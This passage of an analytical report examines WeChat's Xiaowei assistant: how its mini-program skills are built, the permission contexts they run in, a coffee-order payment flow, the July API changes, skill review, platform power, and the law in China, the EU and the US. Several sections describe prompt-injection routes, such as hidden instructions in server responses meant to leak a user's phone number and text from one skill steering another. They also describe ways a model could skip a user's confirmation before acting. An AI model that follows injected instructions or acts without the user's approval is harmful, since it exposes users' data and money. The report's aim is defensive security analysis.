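In development mode, the developer supplies the code for each function and a card that displays the result in the conversation, according to CloudBase (2026), Tencent's cloud service for developers. WeChat calls the code an atomic interface. For example, if a user asks the assistant to add "buy milk" to a to-do list, the model selects the `addTodo` interface and fills in the title. The developer's code then saves the item and returns the data, which the assistant shows on the developer's card.

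The files resemble those of an ordinary agent skill. CloudBase's *mp-skills* lists a SKILL.md file that explains when to use the skill, an mcp.json file that declares the atomic interfaces and their inputs, and folders with the code for the interfaces and cards. These files form a separate part of the mini-program's package, so WeChat can withdraw a skill the same way it withdraws a mini-program.

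WeChat also limits what a skill can make the model do. In development mode, the model can only choose among the interfaces the developer has declared and fill in their inputs, so a malicious SKILL.md could not make it download and run a password stealer the way the altered Paperclip skills did.

An injection could still lead the model to choose the wrong interface or enter the wrong details. It might also target WeChat's own functions. Cailian Press' *微信“小微”来了！数百万个小程序有了AI“总控台* (2026) reports that Xiaowei can change settings, send messages and make calls. 黄青春 writes that, as a safeguard, the assistant drafts messages on a card and the user confirms them before they are sent.

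TMTPost describes strict rules for writing these skills, meant to keep the model from guessing. For example, an atomic interface should take a drink's ID number, not a phrase like "iced orange Americano". The text it returns should give the facts first and then the next step, such as "Order found. Show the confirmation card and wait for the user to tap confirm." If the text contains only the next step, the model may skip the confirmation.

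The model reportedly gives most weight to what an interface returns, less to the descriptions of inputs, and least to the general instructions in SKILL.md, which reviewers can read in full beforehand. If so, the most influential text often comes from the developer's server after the review, while the skill is running.

### Where the code runs and what it may do

WeChat's *运行机制* ("Operating Mechanism") describes how three parties share the work. The AI backend chooses which atomic interfaces to call. The WeChat client runs the developer's code and displays the cards, in an environment separate from the ordinary mini-program. The developer's server provides data such as prices and orders.

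The client and the backend communicate through WeChat's own version of MCP. TMTPost reports that WeChat adapted the standard because mini-programs differ too much from web services, so a skill written for WeChat won't work in other agents.

In the client, atomic interfaces, ordinary cards and live-updating cards each run in their own execution context. These contexts share no global variables and have different rights. WeChat's *API 支持列表* lists the rights as of June, and the table gives examples.

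| Action | Atomic interface | Ordinary card |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user with `wx.login` | Yes | No |
| Send a request to the developer's server with `wx.request` | Yes | No |
| Read the user's location | Yes | No |
| Get the user's phone number | Yes | No |
| Open the payment checkout | Yes, until 3 July | No |
| Send a message to the assistant | No | Yes |
| Open a half-screen page of the mini-program | No | Yes |

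A card that updates live can also log the user in and send requests, but the developer must declare a special scope for it. Half-screen pages run in the same environment as the ordinary mini-program, with some functions restricted.

With this separation, a faulty or malicious ordinary card can't read the customer's location by itself. But ordinary cards can still download files, which involves contacting a server.

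Separate contexts also don't separate the text the model reads. The results of atomic interfaces return to the backend, and the conversation remains visible to the model until the session ends, for instance after 30 minutes in the background. In its description, WeChat doesn't mention any barrier between text from different companies' skills. If a user orders coffee and books a taxi in one session, text from the coffee shop might influence the taxi booking, as can happen with tool servers.

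### A coffee order from request to payment

WeChat's example of the system is a customer who asks for a latte with less sugar from a shop called WeStore. The table follows the June version of the order.

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for the latte | Customer |
| 2 | The backend loads the shop's skill and chooses the `confirmOrder` interface | Model |
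| 3 | The client downloads the skill and runs `confirmOrder`, which identifies the customer with `wx.login` | Developer's code |
| 4 | The shop's server creates an order and returns the details | Developer's server |
| 5 | The backend instructs the client to show the order on a card | Model |
| 6 | The customer checks the order and taps "Confirm payment" | Customer must tap |
| 7 | The backend receives the tap as a message and chooses the `payOrder` interface | Model |
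| 8 | `payOrder` gets the payment details from the shop's server and opens the WeChat Pay checkout | Developer's code |
| 9 | The customer approves the payment | Customer must act |
| 10 | The code checks the payment with the shop's server and returns the result | Developer's code and server |
| 11 | The backend instructs the client to show the result on a card | Model |

The customer confirms twice, but the two confirmations offer different protection. The tap on the card in step 6 sends a message to the model, which then calls `payOrder`. WeChat's diagram shows no separate check that would stop the model from calling `payOrder` too early. At the checkout in step 9, WeChat Pay won't take the money until the customer approves, whatever the model does.

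If the model skipped the card, the customer might miss a mistake in the sugar level but could still refuse to pay. The shop would then have an unpaid order, because its server creates the order before the customer confirms anything.

Other tasks have no checkout to provide this protection. Tencent Cloud offers templates for a skill that finds a shop and joins its queue, and for one that handles hospital registration. When such a task involves no payment, the confirmation card may be the only safeguard, and it works only if the model waits for the user's tap. A developer could make the server reject any booking without separate proof of a tap, but this would take extra work.

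Real orders also involve more choices than WeChat's example. Tencent Cloud's drink template includes searching for a drink, choosing the options and entering an address before payment. The model could misunderstand the customer at any of these steps.

### What changed on 3 July

Less than a month after opening the scheme, WeChat barred atomic interfaces from calling 20 functions. According to its changelog, developers can instead call them from a card or an ordinary mini-program page. In the second case, which WeChat calls a "relay", the assistant hands the task to the page.

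| Purpose | Functions moved |
|---|---|
| Payments and related WeChat services | `requestPayment`, `requestVirtualPayment`, `requestJointPayment`, `verifyPaymentPassword`, `openPublicServicePayment`, `openBusinessView` |
| Choosing a place, address, invoice, photo or file | `chooseLocation`, `chooseAddress`, `chooseInvoiceTitle`, `chooseInvoice`, `chooseMedia`, `chooseMessageFile` |
| Scanning, calling and sharing | `scanCode`, `makePhoneCall`, `shareAppMessage` |
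| Opening a map or document, or saving an image | `openLocation`, `openDocument`, `saveImageToPhotosAlbum` |
| Settings and privacy terms | `openSetting`, `openPrivacyContract` |

Under the June list, atomic interfaces could call 19 of these functions, all except `openPrivacyContract`, which wasn't on the list. Cards could call only four: `openLocation`, `openDocument`, `makePhoneCall` and `shareAppMessage`. The July change therefore took rights away from atomic interfaces and gave cards new ones.

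In the coffee order, `payOrder` can no longer open the checkout in step 8. The developer has to open it from the order card or send the customer to a mini-program page. Mini-program plug-ins similarly have to use a special page for payments. The same changelog entry suspended debugging for cards, so the page was probably easier to test than the card at first. If the shop uses WeChat's address picker for deliveries, the developer has to move that too.

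Most of the 20 functions open a screen that the user has to operate, such as an address list or the camera. Others mainly display something, and one saves an image. Face verification also needs the user to take part, but it wasn't moved. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

The effect is clearer for payments. In June, the checkout could open directly when the model chose an atomic interface. Since July, it has to open from a card or page, where the customer can see what the payment is for if the developer displays it accurately. The customer had to approve the payment under both arrangements.

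The July list omits the functions for reading the user's location and phone number. An atomic interface can't open a map for the user to pick a place, but it can apparently still call `getLocation`, which returns the user's actual position. Step counts also remain available. So the July change did not simply move the functions that expose the most sensitive data.

Other controls presumably still apply to `getLocation`, including WeChat's approval of the developer and the user's consent. The June list includes functions for requesting a permission and checking the user's settings, which suggests that permission scopes work in the new environment. But WeChat stores a user's answer to a permission request, so someone who agreed to share their location with the tea shop a year ago may see no new prompt when the assistant calls `getLocation`.

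Another change that day gave the model less choice over which interface to run next. An atomic interface can now specify the next one in an `apiCalls` field in its response. For example, the shop's code could always check the stock after the customer chooses a drink, without relying on the model to do so. This makes the process more predictable, much like an ordinary program. But because the response can now trigger another interface, developers would need to be careful about letting their server fill in this field.

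### What a skill must pass before the assistant can call it

TMTPost reports that WeChat scores each skill on four measures. A skill needs at least 80 for service delivery, interaction and performance, and at least 60 for scenario coverage. The article describes these standards as public, but WeChat's changelog doesn't contain them. CloudBase's *Connect to wxa-skill-eval Evaluation* states that WeChat will announce its submission standards separately. The scores remain unconfirmed because their only source is the TMTPost article, which is AI-generated.

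CloudBase's guide describes wxa-skill-eval, an official WeChat tool that developers can use to test skills themselves. It simulates conversations with users and produces a report on whether the skill understood the request, took sensible steps and gave a good final answer. The report also shows how many of the skill's interfaces and cards the test covered. The results don't count towards WeChat's review.

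The guide recommends at least 30 test cases for each skill. That is enough to find common faults but can easily miss rarer ones. A skill that fails in 5% of conversations would be a serious problem for a busy coffee shop, but it has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of passing all 30 tests if the tests are independent.

Developers also have to supply the model that drives the test conversations. CloudBase suggests Tencent's hy3 and lists others from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It doesn't list WeLM, the WeChat team's model and the main one behind the Xiaowei assistant, so a skill that works well in these tests might behave differently when Xiaowei uses it.

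The measures in the guide all concern quality, not security. The same is true of the topics planned for CloudBase's unfinished *Evaluation Guide*: whether interfaces work correctly, cards display properly, the model recognises the user's intent and whole tasks succeed, along with performance and stability. Neither page mentions prompt injection, data leaks or unauthorised actions.

WeChat may still check security elsewhere, since a skill has to pass review as well as evaluation. But WeChat's ordinary review was designed for programs whose code determines what happens next, so it might not reveal that the model sometimes calls an interface before the customer has agreed.

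A security test could use the same simulated conversations. The tester might have the shop's server return a drink description with a hidden instruction to pass on the customer's phone number, and check whether any interface sends the number. Another test could repeat the order many times and count how often the model calls `payOrder` before the customer taps. The existing score for sensible steps might catch these early calls, but only if the test cases look for them.

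The first large partners could start before general submissions opened. Caixin's *微信智能体将能调取小程序完成交易和服务* (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan, the travel companies Ctrip and Tongcheng, and the taxi company Didi announced on 8 and 9 June that they had developed and tested their connections jointly with WeChat's team. According to TMTPost, Ctrip had connected in mid-April. WeChat's engineers may have examined these skills more closely than any standard test would, but this joint work is weak evidence of how well the general process works for smaller developers.

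That process took several more months to open. On 3 July WeChat withdrew its first set of evaluation skills, and on 15 July it added a plugin for self-testing. TMTPost reported on 28 October that developers still couldn't submit skills for review, and that WeChat warned them in its documentation to keep the new code out of released versions. DoNews' *微信11月推出十大功能更新，覆盖小程序、公众号、视频号及企微* (2026), a machine-written news brief from 7 December, lists the opening of submissions among WeChat's November updates. If this is correct, the general review had been running for a few weeks at most, too short a time to judge it.

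### Alipay's assistant and what was live by December 2026

Alipay began an invitation-only test of its own assistant, Abao, on 16 June, four days before Xiaowei appeared. 黄 describes a more radical redesign than WeChat's. WeChat added Xiaowei to its existing app, where users open the assistant with an icon, a swipe or a button in a chat. Alipay's AI version puts nearly all of the app's own functions into an interface with two pages, one for Abao and one for the user's assets. Users can still go back to the old interface.

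Alipay controls its mini-programs much as WeChat does, and it must also decide which actions the assistant may complete by itself. The accounts of Abao's June test describe the interface in more detail than the rules for developers, so they don't show whether Alipay separates code and cards as WeChat does.

On 17 June, WeChat Pay also released what Cailian Press calls an "AI card", designed for payments through AI agents. A separate card would be a natural place for a spending limit, but Cailian Press's report doesn't explain what limits the card has or how it works with Xiaowei.

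Xiaowei was still not available to everyone in late October. *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter. On 28 October, TMTPost found that the main entrance, at the top left of WeChat's home screen, was still in limited release. By then, WeChat had added ways to call the assistant from at least 16 places, including search and the desktop version, though not every user could see them all. In November, the assistant's daily users equalled about 2% of WeChat and Weixin's monthly accounts.

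TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) reported on 8 September that WeChat was also testing, in a limited release, a feature that lets a user's assistant contact a friend's assistant. The feature would give attackers another route for prompt injection, through text from the friend's assistant. It also raises a question of consent, because one user's request could lead the friend's assistant to reveal something about the friend.

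Xiaowei can also create simple mini-programs from a spoken or written description. In the June test, only the creator could use such a program, and they couldn't share it. This removes much of the need for review, because a faulty or harmful program can't spread to other users. It doesn't protect creators from faults in their own programs, so WeChat still has to limit what a program can reach on the phone and in the user's account.

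## Platform power and legal responsibility

Tencent can enforce most of WeChat's rules because it admits the developers, reviews their programs, delivers them and runs them itself. With Xiaowei, Tencent also picks which program a customer gets. This gives it power over every business on WeChat and makes it harder to say who should be responsible for a bad choice.

### From no rankings to a single recommendation

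Zhang Xiaolong, WeChat's founder, presented mini-programs in December 2016 and promised no store and no recommendations, according to TMTPost's *Everything You Need To Know About WeChat's New Cloud-Based App Platform*. People would mostly open a program by scanning a QR code, for example at a restaurant's door. They could also search, but usually only by the program's full name. Tencent Cloud Developer's *Zhang Xiaolong's Talk on WeChat Mini Programs* explains that WeChat restricted search to prevent abuse. A tea shop therefore had to find its own customers, but WeChat had little influence over which shop they chose.

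WeChat has since moved away from this promise. TMTPost reports that in October 2026 some users got a redesigned mini-program page with a search box, recommendation slots and separate sections for mini-games, short dramas, local services and AI services.

Xiaowei goes further, because it may offer one shop where a page would list several. WeChat doesn't let the assistant recommend or call mini-programs that haven't connected to it. This gives developers a reason to connect, but connecting doesn't guarantee that the assistant will choose them.

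Part of this rule is hard to avoid, because the assistant can't call functions that nobody has written for it, and few developers would want WeChat to operate their pages without permission. But the assistant could recommend an unconnected tea shop without calling its functions or operating its pages, and leave the customer to open its mini-program. The ban on recommending such shops therefore looks more like an incentive to connect than a technical necessity.

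WeChat has published little about how the assistant chooses among connected programs, except that its backend uses the user's request and the skills developers have written to decide what to call. TMTPost found no published rules for ranking the skills that pass WeChat's evaluation. Huxiu's *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026) suggests that clear descriptions, stable interfaces, transparent prices and a record of completed orders will influence the choice. This is a commentator's guess, made the day after WeChat published its guidance. TMTPost also claims that a new program with a well-written skill competes equally with an established one, but nobody outside WeChat can confirm this while the ranking rules are secret.

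The first partners were mostly large companies, and TMTPost describes one of them, Tongcheng, as a long-standing Tencent partner. Early access does not prove that Xiaowei favours them, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a bias. A researcher can see which shops rank below a favoured one in a list of search results, but if an assistant names only one shop, the researcher would have to repeat the request from many accounts and rule out innocent explanations, such as the user's location or past orders.

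### Lost advertising and unclear credit for sales

Many small developers earn money by showing adverts on their pages. In automatic mode, the assistant can operate those pages while the customer stays in the conversation, so the customer may never see an advert. TMTPost also reports that developers have no clear way to tell whether a sale came from the assistant or from a customer who opened the program. Without that information, a tea shop can't work out whether connecting to the assistant was worth the effort. Customers may also not notice which shop's program the assistant used, which makes it harder for the shop to build a reputation.

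黄 expects advertising to change along with this. If users see only one suggestion, the platform has fewer places to put adverts, but it could sell the suggestion itself. Nothing in these accounts shows that WeChat sells suggestions.

Someone also has to pay for the model's computing. *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, said the total cost could be significant with about 1.4 billion users. The article leaves open whether WeChat, the developers or the merchants will pay.

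Developers may connect anyway. 黄 argues that they have always let WeChat control distribution, search and payment in return for access to its users, so they give up less by connecting than the owner of an independent app would. App owners worry about who will hold the customer relationship, set the order of recommendations and keep the transaction data.

### When an outside agent operates WeChat

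In December 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, released the Doubao assistant, which could operate WeChat from outside the app. It came built into the Nubia M153, a phone made with ZTE. The American law and security publication Lawfare calls the M153 the first smartphone with an AI agent embedded in the operating system. A user could state a goal, and the assistant would work through several apps to reach it.

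Within days, users reported that WeChat showed a warning about an abnormal login environment and logged them out when the assistant tried to use it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the assistant. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that two major banking apps also seemed to block it. *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (Caixin Global, 2025) names Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay among the other apps that reportedly restricted the phone's users.

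The warnings have a good security explanation. In Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), the cybersecurity specialist Yeoh Chai Yeow says they appeared because the assistant imitated human taps, which triggered the apps' existing controls. Fraudsters' software imitates taps too. WeChat also treats some taps as consent, and it can't easily tell an outside agent's taps from the user's. ByteDance evidently accepted some of the concerns, since it later limited what Doubao could do in finance, rewards and gaming.

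The commercial explanation also fits these events. An agent that operates every app decides which service the user gets, and Tencent and Alibaba both wanted that role for their own assistants. Caixin Global presents the block as part of Tencent's effort to keep control of its ecosystem. There were also reports that Chinese regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives over security and competition, but a source quoted in TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) called them untrue.

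Later events show that WeChat can work with outside agents when it wants to. By June 2026 the phone maker Honor had connected its agent to WeChat through an agent-to-agent protocol, a standard way for two agents to exchange requests. Cheng's sources expected Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to follow. This route is probably safer than reading the screen, because WeChat can identify the calling agent and limit its requests. It also lets WeChat decide who may connect. The security explanation would be more convincing if WeChat published conditions that any agent, including ByteDance's, could meet.

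### Apple's rules for mini-programs

On an iPhone, WeChat has to follow Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which make a host app responsible for every mini-program it offers. Apple can reject the whole app if one mini-program breaks the rules. The same section of the guidelines covers chatbots and plug-ins, so it also applies to agent apps that offer plug-ins on an iPhone.

The host must let users report objectionable content and must limit access by age. It needs Apple's permission before it gives mini-programs access to the iPhone's own functions, and the user's explicit consent each time it shares data or a privacy permission with one of them. It must also provide an index with links to all its mini-programs, but another guideline forbids an interface for third-party apps or plug-ins that resembles the App Store or serves as a general-interest collection.

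Apple similarly controls how customers pay for digital goods. It usually takes 30% of sales, but its *Mini Apps Partner Program* lets participating hosts keep 85% of qualifying sales if they use Apple's payment system, support its age checks and get its approval for a list of their mini-programs. Bloomberg's *Apple, Tencent Agree to 15% Cut of WeChat Mini App Spending* (2025) reports that Tencent agreed to join, which settled a long dispute over payments in WeChat's mini-games.

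In March 2026 Apple lowered its share of these sales in mainland China from 15% to 12%. Chen (2026), in *Apple cuts China App Store commission fees after government pressure*, reports that the cut followed apparent pressure from Chinese regulators. If a player spends 100 yuan in a qualifying mini-game, Apple now takes 12 yuan. It takes nothing from the tea shop's sales, because apps can't use Apple's in-app purchase system for physical goods.

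Apple's lower commission rate excludes mini-programs that the host controls. A host therefore pays Apple less on an outside developer's game than on its own, which slightly discourages it from favouring its own games. But the rules protect Apple's store and commission as well as iPhone users. They add a check on WeChat without removing the underlying problem, because Apple's decisions also bind people who had no part in making them.

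### Protection, self-interest and the open alternative

WeChat's central control protects users because every mini-program must pass review and WeChat can remove it later. An outside agent could undo some of this protection by tapping through prompts meant for the user.

The same powers let WeChat exclude a competitor or favour a partner, and the affected company has no alternative on the platform. WeChat can also describe almost any restriction as a security measure, because it holds the evidence about threats. It can want both to protect users and to help its own business, so showing that a rule protects users doesn't show that WeChat applies it fairly.

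Open registries largely avoid this problem. A developer whom ClawHub rejects can publish the same skill on GitHub, and users can still install it. Even Tencent distributes some of its work through GitHub, including a CloudBase skill for adding AI to mini-programs that developers can install with one command. But this freedom leaves users less protected, as the malicious copies that survived on GitHub show.

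Open distribution still leaves registries and hosts with power over ranking. A registry decides what appears on its front page, and the host's model selects which installed skill to use. Attackers can also exploit simple rankings. The altered Paperclip skills, for example, appeared on a trending list based on install counts.

A platform could keep central review and still limit its influence over which services customers choose. It could publish its ranking criteria, label paid suggestions and let customers set a default tea shop. It could also record which other services the assistant considered, so that an auditor could check for favouritism. None of these measures would require WeChat to admit an unsafe program, but publishing detailed criteria would help developers game the rankings.

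### What Chinese law asks of a mini-program platform

China's 2022 rules on mobile app information services, which are in force, treat a mini-program platform as a distributor, alongside app stores and browser plug-in platforms. The platform must verify developers' identities, review programs before listing them and act against those that break the law, for example by warning the developer or removing the program. In the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, the preamble cites China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the basis for the rules. Chinese law therefore requires some of WeChat's checks on developers.

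The E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, deals with harm more directly. A trading platform shares liability with a seller if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that the seller's goods were unsafe. For goods that affect life or health, a platform can also be responsible if it failed to check the seller's qualifications. So if the tea makes a customer ill, the shop could be liable, and so could a platform that never checked the shop's food licence. The law also requires platforms to label paid search rankings as advertising, but it doesn't specify whether an assistant's single suggestion counts as a search ranking.

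How far these duties apply to WeChat depends on its role in a given transaction. In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a copyright claim against Tencent over another company's mini-programs, reasoning that the content was on the developer's servers, where Tencent could not delete individual items. A higher court upheld the result. That reasoning fits a platform that only connects a customer to a program, but it fits less well when Xiaowei selects the shop and fills in the order. 黄 asks whether the platform, the model or the developer should be responsible for a bad recommendation, and current law gives no specific answer.

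### Chinese rules for agents

Chinese authorities have begun to write rules specifically for agents, but most are guidance or drafts. Three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued policy guidelines on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the guidelines define agents broadly enough to include Xiaowei. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk fields such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will rely on self-regulation. Although that headline calls them "Regulations", the guidelines set a direction for later rules and are not a statute.

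On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) approved work on the mandatory standard that TMTPost mentioned, which will set basic security requirements for agent applications. The drafters have 18 months, until about the end of 2027. The notice names the drafting organisations, including China Mobile, but contains no requirements, so it does not confirm TMTPost's list of likely ones, such as activity logs and clear authorisation.

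A separate draft guide covers how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). This guide could affect tool servers more directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records that the public consultation closed on 12 August.

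Two other sets of documents are already out. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) covers security guidelines for companies, which call for an assessment before an agent is deployed. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, describes eight national documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools. The headline calls them standards, but they are officially guidance documents.

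| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 app rules and the E-Commerce Law | In force |
| Policy guidelines of May 2026 | Issued, but they depend on later rules |
| Security guidelines for companies that deploy agents | Issued as guidance |
| Eight documents on connecting agents | Issued as guidance |
| Guide on how agents interact with each other and with tools | Draft, consultation closed |
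| Mandatory security standard for agent applications | Approved for drafting, not in force |
| Logging and authorisation duties in that standard | Only reported |

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that app stores in China must verify the compliance of AI companion services before listing them. A similar duty for agent registries would fit this approach, but none of the measures in the table clearly creates one.

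### The European Union and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has no special category for agent marketplaces. A registry that stores skills for other people would probably count as a hosting service, which is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it learns of it. Larger platforms where consumers buy from businesses must also collect and check the sellers' identity details. That duty could cover a marketplace for paid plugins, but probably not a registry where hobbyists share skills for free.

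The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and in some cases from an online platform that appeared to be the supplier. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's skill may have no such claim against its author. A company that sells an agent with that skill built in would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

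The Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services above rivals' on the platforms it covers. An agent marketplace is subject to this ban only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated.

The United States has no federal statute on agent marketplaces. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. A registry that only lists a malicious skill could rely on this protection, but it doesn't cover material the company helped create. An agent's host may do more than display a skill, because its model can select the skill, interpret it and run commands. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to harm caused this way.
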